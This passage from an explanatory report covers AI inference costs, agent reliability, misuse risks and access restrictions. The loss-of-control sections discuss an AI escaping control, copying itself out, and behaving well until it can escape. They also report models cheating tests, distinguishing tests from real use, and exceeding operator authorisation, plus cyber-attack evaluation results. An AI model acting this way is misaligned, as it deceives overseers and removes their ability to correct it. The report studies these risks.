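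The same reasoning applies to stolen and open-weight models. Someone who steals a model to sell its services on a large scale saves little if most of the expense is in running it. Ord concludes that inference scaling makes protecting model weights somewhat less important and somewhat reduces both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models. But he makes an exception for people who want high performance on only a few tasks. The thieves who most worry security officials may well be among them, which seriously weakens the case for relaxing protection.

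Money can't buy unlimited ability, though, because current methods often reach a plateau where more inference compute doesn't help. Ord says it takes a lot of research and engineering to get past it. This is a bigger problem for a terrorist group that has money but no AI engineers than for a government. Developers also keep raising the amount of compute at which the plateau begins. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

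High costs mostly delay poorer attackers. Suppose a dangerous project costs $1 million and a group has $10,000. The price has to fall 100-fold before the group can afford it, which takes a little over three years if prices fall fourfold a year and less than two if they fall 13-fold a year. Defenders could use that time to fix vulnerabilities or screen orders of dangerous materials, but if they don't, the high price only postpones the harm.

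While AI is expensive, governments and large firms would have the advantage. Ord expects richer users to get more capable AI, and he points out that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference compute. A large bank could have AI study every contract for days, while its small competitors could afford only quick answers. If richer intelligence agencies and political campaigns had the same advantage, expensive AI could concentrate power even if developers charged everyone the same price.

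Among AI companies, however, high running costs could increase competition. Software companies usually spend a lot on development and very little on serving each additional customer, which favours a few very large companies. If most of the expense is in serving customers, size helps less, and Ord thinks smaller companies might be able to compete. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models already offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models mostly led at the highest level of performance. Customers would then have many suppliers for ordinary work, but a few companies could still own the most powerful AI.

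### Wages while machines cost more than people

Employers have no financial reason to replace a worker who costs less than an AI system. In a 2025 paper on AI that could do all economically valuable work, Pascual Restrepo argued that wages would eventually approach the cost of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. While compute is scarce and each task needs a lot of it, this cost is high and supports wages, but that support weakens as compute gets cheaper.

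For example, if AI needs $200 of compute to do an hour of a technician's work, employers will keep hiring technicians at $60 an hour. If the cost of compute fell fourfold each year, the AI would cost the same as the technician after about ten months, and $12.50 an hour after two years. The technician's job might last longer if the AI needed a lot of checking. But the wage could start to fall before then because employers would know what was coming, and young people might avoid the profession.

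Expensive AI would also put some highly paid workers at risk before office clerks, whereas earlier machines often replaced people in routine jobs. An AI that cost $200 an hour would save money only where people earned more than that, as some lawyers and consultants do. Clerks would be safe until the price had fallen much further. This assumes AI is equally good at both kinds of work and costs the same for both. If clerical tasks need much less reasoning, AI could be cheap enough to replace clerks from the start.

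Redwood's figure of 3% suggests that computing costs no longer protect wages for the software tasks that AI can complete. Many programmers are still protected because AI can't do some of their work and someone has to check the rest. Human-level AI could be expensive at first, as Ord expects, but only if its additional abilities need far more compute than today's models use.

### What expensive AI means for regulators

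Ord expects data-centre monitoring, identity checks on customers and export controls on chips to become less effective, making dangerous uses of AI harder to detect even when they are expensive. A large training run works best in a single data centre, where officials can see the building and its power supply, but inference can run in many places at once. A customer could split a $1 million project among 20 accounts with different cloud companies, and each company would see a bill of $50,000, which is normal for a business.

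Compute records could still help if companies shared them, or if only one company offered a capable enough model. But the records show only how much computation someone used, not what it was for. Hundreds of hours of reasoning about a protein could be part of a search for a medicine or for a toxin. To tell the difference, a company would have to look at the content, which it can't do when customers run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

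Rules based on training compute can also miss models that get their capability from inference compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. It would fall below both thresholds. He would still keep thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though he warns that this would complicate the rules.

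Regulators could also rely more on tests of what a model can do, but testers would have to spend as much as a determined attacker might. A test that allows $100 per task shows little about what a government could achieve with $1 million. Thorough tests are already expensive. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account.

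If companies use most of their inference compute to train better models, outsiders may not see the results. Ord points out that the AI Act requires oversight only once a developer puts a model on the EU market. A company could therefore make its internal models much more capable without regulators knowing. He suggests requiring companies to disclose their systems' current abilities and their plans for improving them.

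Expensive tests could give early warning of dangerous abilities. If a model can complete a dangerous task with $1 million of compute, and the price falls fourfold each year, the same task would cost about $1,000 after five years. Regulators who learned of the result immediately could prepare before many more people could afford it. If they tested only at everyday prices, they would learn of the ability at about the same time as criminals did.

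## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent can be good at every step of a job and still fail most of the time. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The agent then completes 37% of such jobs (0.99^100). If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete 90%. Yet the two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

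### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail in roughly this way. He assumes that the agent's chance of failing is the same in every minute that a person would need for the task. Completing a task of length a + b is then exactly as hard as completing one of length a and another of length b:

S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

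Here S is the probability of success. This equation requires an exponential curve, so S halves whenever the task gets longer by a certain fixed amount. That amount is the 50% time horizon, T50, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the equation for t gives the longest task the agent can do with a success rate of p:

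horizon at p = T50 × log2(1/p)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 of T50, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 of T50, or about 1/70. An agent that completes four-hour tasks half the time could complete 77-minute tasks 80% of the time and tasks of about three and a half minutes 99% of the time.

The half-life model works quite well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used. Its T50 was 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's figure was 15. The model works much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's older set of tasks, METR (2026) puts its T50 at 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27. On the same tasks, GPT-5 had a T50 of 138 minutes, not the 217 that Hobbs and colleagues give. The model predicts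 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with their figure of 26. Both agents fail at fairly short tasks more often than they would if their failure rates were constant.

### A failure rate that changes

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time. In terms of T50 it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The shape parameter k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the beginning will probably survive the next part. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out.

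The two figures for Opus 4.5 are enough to calculate k. The 80% horizon is now T50 × 0.32^(1/k), and 27 minutes is 0.093 of 289 minutes, so

k = ln(0.32) ÷ ln(0.093) ≈ 0.48

METR itself uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that can pass through the same two points. The three curves have very different implications for Opus 4.5 outside the range between those points:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at a 24-hour task |
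|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 3% |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 22% |
| METR's logistic curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 28% |

With a falling failure rate, an agent would succeed at very long tasks several times as often as the half-life model predicts, but the tasks it could complete 99% of the time would be shorter than predicted. The horizons of a few seconds show that T50 is a poor guide to high reliability, though they aren't realistic estimates, because they extrapolate from two points to tasks unlike those that anyone would give an agent. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's result and reported that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic curve's when each is fitted to all the data. Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well, with each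 doing better for seven AI models. Ord concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

Even the 27 minutes is uncertain, because METR reads it off a fitted curve. A later note, METR (2026), says that AI models occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial, which flattens the logistic curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 were also twice as long as measured, k would be 0.68 instead of 0.48, which is within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models. The flattening may also explain a mismatch that puzzled Ord. He had expected an unusually low k for Opus 4.5 because of its short 80% horizon, but Hamilton's fit gave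 it an ordinary one.

Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for people. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would give them a success rate of less than 1% at 12 hours, while a k of 0.37 gives 22%. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their errors, so someone who understands a task well enough to get started rarely fails later. Larger AI models have a lower failure rate throughout, but he found no sign that their k is getting closer to the human value.

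### Whether agents really get safer as they go

The falling failure rate could also be an illusion caused by mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of ten hours, and the failure rate within each task is constant. The agent then succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of eleven-hour tasks. Its apparent chance of failing drops from 28% in the first hour to 7% in the eleventh, given that it has succeeded until then. This drop occurs without the agent becoming more reliable, because by the tenth hour it has already failed at almost all the hard tasks and the remaining successes are nearly all on easy ones.

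Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Hamilton's results, with k below 1, are also compatible with a constant rate within each task. Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice should be as likely as succeeding once at a task less than twice as long.

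In METR's public data, Zhao found no clear sign that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five leading models in the older release, succeeding twice at a task was typically as likely as succeeding once at a task only 1.3 times as long, which suggests a rising rate. In the newer release, this result disappears when the analysis is limited to tasks that METR timed people doing. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks involve the same kinds of work as short ones. Zhao is the sole author of the preprint and says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The preprint gives good reason to doubt that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues, but only weak evidence that they become more likely to fail.

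An experiment can avoid the problem by making the same kind of task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs and compared different curves for 36 combinations of model and task. A constant failure rate fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. The kind of task affected how fast success declined almost as much as the model did. Ord's original idea may therefore be roughly right for one kind of work at a time, even though it fails for a mixture of tasks. An employer deciding how far to trust an agent would learn more from running it repeatedly on their own tasks than from any general curve.

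### Reliability apart from ability

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails the other half, or that it succeeds at every task half the time. GPT-5 is between the two. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can learn to avoid the tasks it always fails, which are beyond its ability. The tasks with mixed results are within its ability, but it doesn't complete them reliably.

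Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability on its own. They are at Princeton University, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who also wrote "AI as Normal Technology", are among them. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures for them:

| Dimension | Question | How they tested it |
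|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, tools that fail a fifth of the time |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | Comparing its stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | An AI judge looking for broken rules and rating the harm |

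The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks. One set had 165 tasks that required web research and work with files. In the other, agents dealt with an airline's customers, for example by changing bookings or paying refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

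Over the two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness in the models wherever it could. Across runs, the agents chose similar kinds of actions but carried them out in different orders. They mostly coped well with broken tools, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could make some of them fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

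Recent models improved more in other respects. Their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate, and they break the rules less often. Their most common violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But a model's average confidence can match its success rate even if it is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the research tasks, models did not clearly get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and some of the newest got worse. This is a serious problem for users who want to check only the doubtful results.

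The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of successful runs. An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, just like one that always succeeds. If a better model then solves the task three times out of five, the score falls to 0.04. New abilities can therefore lower the score at first, and agents can become more useful without the score rising. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. Its finding that reworded instructions can cause failures doesn't depend on the consistency formula and is better evidence of a lasting weakness.

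Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it has more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time could be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable as a customer-service agent whose refunds take effect immediately.

### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how agents performed when OpenAI's researchers used them for real work. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

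Under the half-life model, occasional help from a person greatly improves an agent's chance of completing a long task. An agent with a half-life of four hours would complete an eight-hour task alone 25% of the time. If a person checks the work halfway through and corrects every mistake so far, only mistakes in the second half can make the task fail, and the success rate rises to 50%. With a check after every hour, it would be 84%. A company can therefore get a lot of long work out of agents that would usually fail alone, but it has to pay for the person's time. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff, so staff already had to divide their attention among several agents.

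OpenAI's figure measures more than error, because a researcher might also intervene to add information or because the goal has changed, as people do with human colleagues. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and these may have been the messiest ones. Still, the figure covers only successful tasks, so it shows how much human help can contribute to a success rate. It also fits Naam's argument that benchmark time horizons exaggerate what agents achieve at work.

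### How long unreliability may last

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter, every 204 days. If the two keep growing at the same rate as each other, agents will reach 80% success at any given task length two to two and a half doublings after they reach 50%. That delay would be 14 to 18 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling, but 8 to 10 months at four months per doubling.

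The data don't show whether the gap has widened since then. The uncorrected estimates suggest that it has. The gap was nearly elevenfold for Opus 4.5 and tenfold for Opus 4.6, for which METR's note implies horizons of about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes. But when METR tried to correct for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people, the horizons for Opus 4.6 became about 7 hours 40 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a sixfold gap. METR warns that this correction is very uncertain.

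Higher success rates would take longer. If horizons double every four months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the delays after an agent first reaches 50% at a given length are:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 13 months |
| 99% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 3 years | 6 years |

If horizons doubled every seven months, all these delays would be 1.75 times as long. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend, but has not measured them. It says measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Developers could shorten the delay by training agents to notice their own mistakes. Researchers who read 63 failed runs for the original paper found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while earlier ones tended to repeat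 it. Running a task several times and keeping the best result would also help, but only where someone can recognise a success without too much time or money.

The tests behind these trends have reached the limit of what they can measure. METR's newer set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's public chart ends with this model. A few tasks can also change the result a lot. On private tasks alone, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 7 hours instead of 12, mainly because it had done very well on a small group of public tasks about AI research.

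Nguyen and Fithian found another problem, which especially affects the 80% horizon. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' 80% horizons were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range as recently as Opus 4.5, so some of their growth may reflect quite small gains in reliability.

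The delays could be much longer outside software. METR (2026) reports in an earlier note that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models misread the screen. Even if these horizons also doubled every four months, they would trail those for software by about two years.

### The example of self-driving cars

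Self-driving cars took a long time to get from impressive demonstrations to dependable service. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert in a race organised by the US military's research agency. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, but the project's successor, Waymo, didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix, Arizona. For most of those years the cars could handle ordinary driving, and the remaining work was largely on rare situations, which a company may encounter only after many thousands of miles.

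Progress in driving has also been slower than in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that Tesla's self-driving improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. With a constant failure rate, going from 99% to 99.9% success requires a half-life ten times as long. That would take about five and a half years at Tesla's pace, or 13 months if the half-life doubled every four months.

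The comparison with self-driving cars is probably too pessimistic for most office work. A car can kill someone before anyone can correct it, so it must be extremely reliable to be useful without a driver. A programmer can test an agent's code and throw it away if it doesn't work, which is why agents became widely useful while they still failed often. Developers can also run thousands of software tasks in parallel, whereas cars must deal with real roads, weather and regulators.

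Driverless cars were an easier problem in one respect, though. Driving is a single task with fairly stable rules, and Waymo could begin in a few well-mapped districts, with staff ready to help remotely when a car got stuck. An office agent may get a new kind of task every day, and its mistakes can go unnoticed for months. Agents that move money or run equipment are closer to driverless cars than to coding assistants, and a delay of many years is plausible for them.

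## Which dangers unreliable AI reduces and which it increases

Unreliability matters much less when someone can try again. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 96% chance in nine. It is therefore almost as useful as a reliable agent to someone who can run it nine times and can tell when an attempt has worked.

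But some failures have consequences. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance q of ending the whole project, for instance by alerting the police or destroying something irreplaceable. Someone who keeps trying until they succeed or a failure stops them will eventually succeed with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

| Chance that a failure ends the project | Eventual success if 30% of attempts work | Eventual success if 3% of attempts work |
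|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 76% |
| 10% | 81% | 24% |
| 50% | 46% | 6% |
| 100% | 30% | 3% |

Making the AI ten times less reliable only delays success if failures have no consequences, but it makes success ten times less likely if a single failure ends the project. Both rules overstate the danger when a model can't do a task at all.

### Misuse

Much cybercrime is near the top of the table. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who want to make as much money as possible from many victims and don't care which ones. It hardly matters to them if an AI agent makes up facts or leaves a break-in half finished. A shortage of skilled people used to limit such attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic attacks on everyone. Even a mediocre agent could tailor attacks to thousands of small organisations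 that were never worth an expert's time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how often AI agents can take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. At these rates, two attempts by the newer version are about as likely to produce at least one success as five by the older one. Ten attempts are too few to measure either rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 of 10 is about 7% to 65%. But even at 7%, a success would take only about 14 attempts on average.

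Attackers can also use more compute on each attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents did steadily better on AISI's simulated networks as their inference compute increased, with no sign of a plateau.

However, the 32-step network had no active defenders, and the agents lost nothing by setting off alarms. The retry formula also applies to defenders, because each mistake gives them another chance to notice the attack. If an agent makes ten mistakes and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one in 65% of attacks. Unreliability therefore protects organisations much better if they monitor their networks.

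In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder network, with stronger security and no planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Defenders may therefore get little time between models that always fail and models that always succeed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so even if only one run in 20 had worked, an attacker would have spent about $3,400 per success.

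This network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to the attack. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI sees no evidence that progress in these abilities will slow, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

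Biological weapons are further down the table. Laboratory work is slow, materials cost money, and mistakes can injure people or attract attention. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading mid-2025 models without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, and could retry as often as they liked. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

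Unlimited attempts may have helped so little because people didn't always know what they were doing wrong. The models often made mistakes in the more technical work, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners lacked the knowledge to notice. Someone who tries again with the same bad advice is likely to fail for the same reason. Much of the work also depends on manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

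The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and in a pooled analysis, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, because both models and users are improving. But they also provided a laboratory and materials, which a terrorist group would have to obtain without attracting attention.

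Low success rates are also less reassuring when many people try. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. Catching one group would not necessarily stop the others.

### Accidents

Unreliable AI causes accidents only where people rely on it. If an AI system got half of all prescriptions wrong, no hospital would use it without checking every prescription. The danger may be greatest when a system is right so often that people stop checking its work.

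Suppose an agent gets one prescription in ten wrong, and a pharmacist who knows this catches 90% of the errors. Ten prescriptions in 1,000 then reach patients with a mistake. A better agent gets only one in 100 wrong, but the pharmacist now finds errors so rarely that she starts to skim and catches only 20% of them. Eight in 1,000 then reach patients with a mistake, even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors. If the hospital also gives the new agent five times as many prescriptions, patients will receive four times as many wrong ones as they did with the first agent.

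Something similar can happen with self-driving cars. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee supervising it was looking at her phone. Checking only the cases the AI is unsure about is also risky, given what Rabanser and colleagues found about models' confidence.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If they fail independently, the company can expect about ten mistakes a day and hire people to correct them. If the same unusual situation confuses every copy, there might be no mistakes for almost three years and then 10,000 in a day. The average is the same, but the company would be much less prepared. Ordinary software already fails like this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million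 Windows computers. But a developer who finds a shared fault can fix it in every copy.

Competition can lead companies to use AI before it is reliable enough. Suppose that launching an agent a year early would earn a company $10 million, but with a 5% chance of an accident that costs the company $50 million and other people $500 million. The company's expected loss is only $2.5 million, so it has a financial reason to launch, even though the total expected loss is $27.5 million. Making the company pay for harm to others would remove that incentive, but only if courts can trace the harm to the company and it can afford to pay.

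### Loss of control

Unreliability would often make it harder for an AI to escape its operators' control. The AI would have to complete many steps without a serious mistake, and one failure could lead people to shut it down and inspect the other copies. If an agent's chance of success halves with every four hours of a task, as in the half-life model, it would complete a 40-hour escape about once in 1,000 attempts.

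This protection depends on people recognising a failed escape. If agents often behave strangely, operators may mistake a failed escape for another bug and let the AI continue. Unreliability makes each attempt less likely to work, but it could also let the AI make more attempts.

It also matters whether an AI's failures serve a consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined this by dividing errors into two parts:

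error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ between attempts. Suppose an agent has to pay a $100 invoice. If it always pays $110, the error is all bias. If it pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half, the average is right and the error is all variance. The researchers define "incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so the agent that always pays $110 scores 0 and the erratic one scores 1.

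An AI that consistently pursued a wrong goal would have high bias. Its errors would add up, whereas random errors partly cancel out. If 1,000 agents each overpay by $10, their employer loses $10,000. If each is equally likely to overpay or underpay by $10, the total will typically be off by only about $300. Many accidents don't cancel out this way, however, because giving one patient too little medicine doesn't make up for giving another too much.

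Hägele and colleagues tested leading models of mid-2025 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their errors. In a later summary, the researchers call this their most robust finding. The effect of model size was less clear. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones.

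Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly. As models become more capable, they may pursue the goal they learned in training more consistently, even if it isn't what the developers wanted.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure ignores how often a model fails. A model that almost always succeeded could score close to 1 if its rare errors were random, and could still be very dangerous. The post also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the results provide little evidence about superintelligence.

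One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated the implications. Another defended the paper in the discussion of the post, arguing that bad behaviour is less dangerous if it varies between copies and over time. This researcher also said that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve something its developers didn't want. But it would show up only if it misbehaved during the tests. An AI that behaved well until it had a chance to escape would make no errors for the researchers to analyse.

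*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer attempts at the same question were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. It suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. If so, the result may reflect the questions more than the models.

An incoherent AI could still be powerful. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, had earlier suggested that an AI's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By this formula, an AI with ten times a person's ability would be twice as effective as that person even if it applied only 20% of its ability coherently.

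AISI's December results suggest that the best models can now work through some long tasks without becoming incoherent. The median run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, and the model reached its assigned goal in every run. This makes incoherence a poor reason to expect that AI couldn't carry out a long plan, though it doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who studied failures.

### Early failures as warnings

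Unreliable AI could make loss of control less likely in the long run, because people could learn from early failures while those failures are still survivable. For example, if an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server but gets the password wrong, its developer learns of the problem with almost no harm done. If AI were reliable from the start, the first attempt might succeed.

This works only if people take the failures seriously. They can often blame a failure on a loophole in the test or an ambiguous instruction, and they will often be right. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of AISI cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. This could mean that models will ignore limits whenever it helps them reach a goal, or just that these tests were easy to exploit.

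Developers can also correct the failures they see without fixing the cause. Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 kinds of situation, and the developer tests 100 of them. Further training might correct 90 of the tested ones but only 10 of the others. Failures in testing would fall by 90%, but half of the original problems would remain, nearly all in untested situations. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to find the remaining problems before release.

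During 2026, agents from leading developers repeatedly went beyond what their operators had authorised. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September delayed valuable work, which is some evidence that developers take warnings seriously. But the first pause did not prevent the incident that led to the second, and by December AISI was testing a newer OpenAI model that took over AISI's hardest network in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed.

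Potential victims can also be slow to act on warnings. After AISI's December results, the NCSC advised organisations to monitor their systems continuously and deal with vulnerabilities within hours. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

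## How access to frontier AI has been restricted

Developers and the US government restricted several frontier models in 2026, mostly to give defenders months to repair their systems before attackers could get the same dangerous models. OpenAI had already released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it for propaganda, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. In 2026, the US government began to make some of these decisions itself.

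### Who decides and who can object

| Restriction | Who decides | Usual grounds | What an excluded user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps a model in-house | The developer | The model is unsafe or not good enough | Wait |
| Developer releases it to chosen partners | The developer, sometimes with the government | Defenders need a head start | Apply to the developer |
| Developer blocks some abilities | The developer | The other abilities are safe to sell | Apply for fewer blocks |
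| Government vets customers | The White House | National security | No published procedure |
| Government delays a release | Federal agencies, by agreement with the developer | Time for security tests | Wait |
| Government bans access | The Commerce Department | National security | Rely on the developer to negotiate or sue |

Outsiders may still study a model that its developer keeps in-house. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. The four firms will look for hidden misbehaviour and weak safeguards, but OpenAI still decides who can use the models.

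Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that developers also affect competition between security companies when they choose partners. RUSI objects that each developer sets its own terms, without common standards. A security company that OpenAI rejects can try Anthropic, but it has no independent body to appeal to.

Developers block abilities mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Developers set these to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A narrow classifier might block 90 of the dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. A broader classifier might block 99 of the dangerous requests and 20,000 harmless ones.

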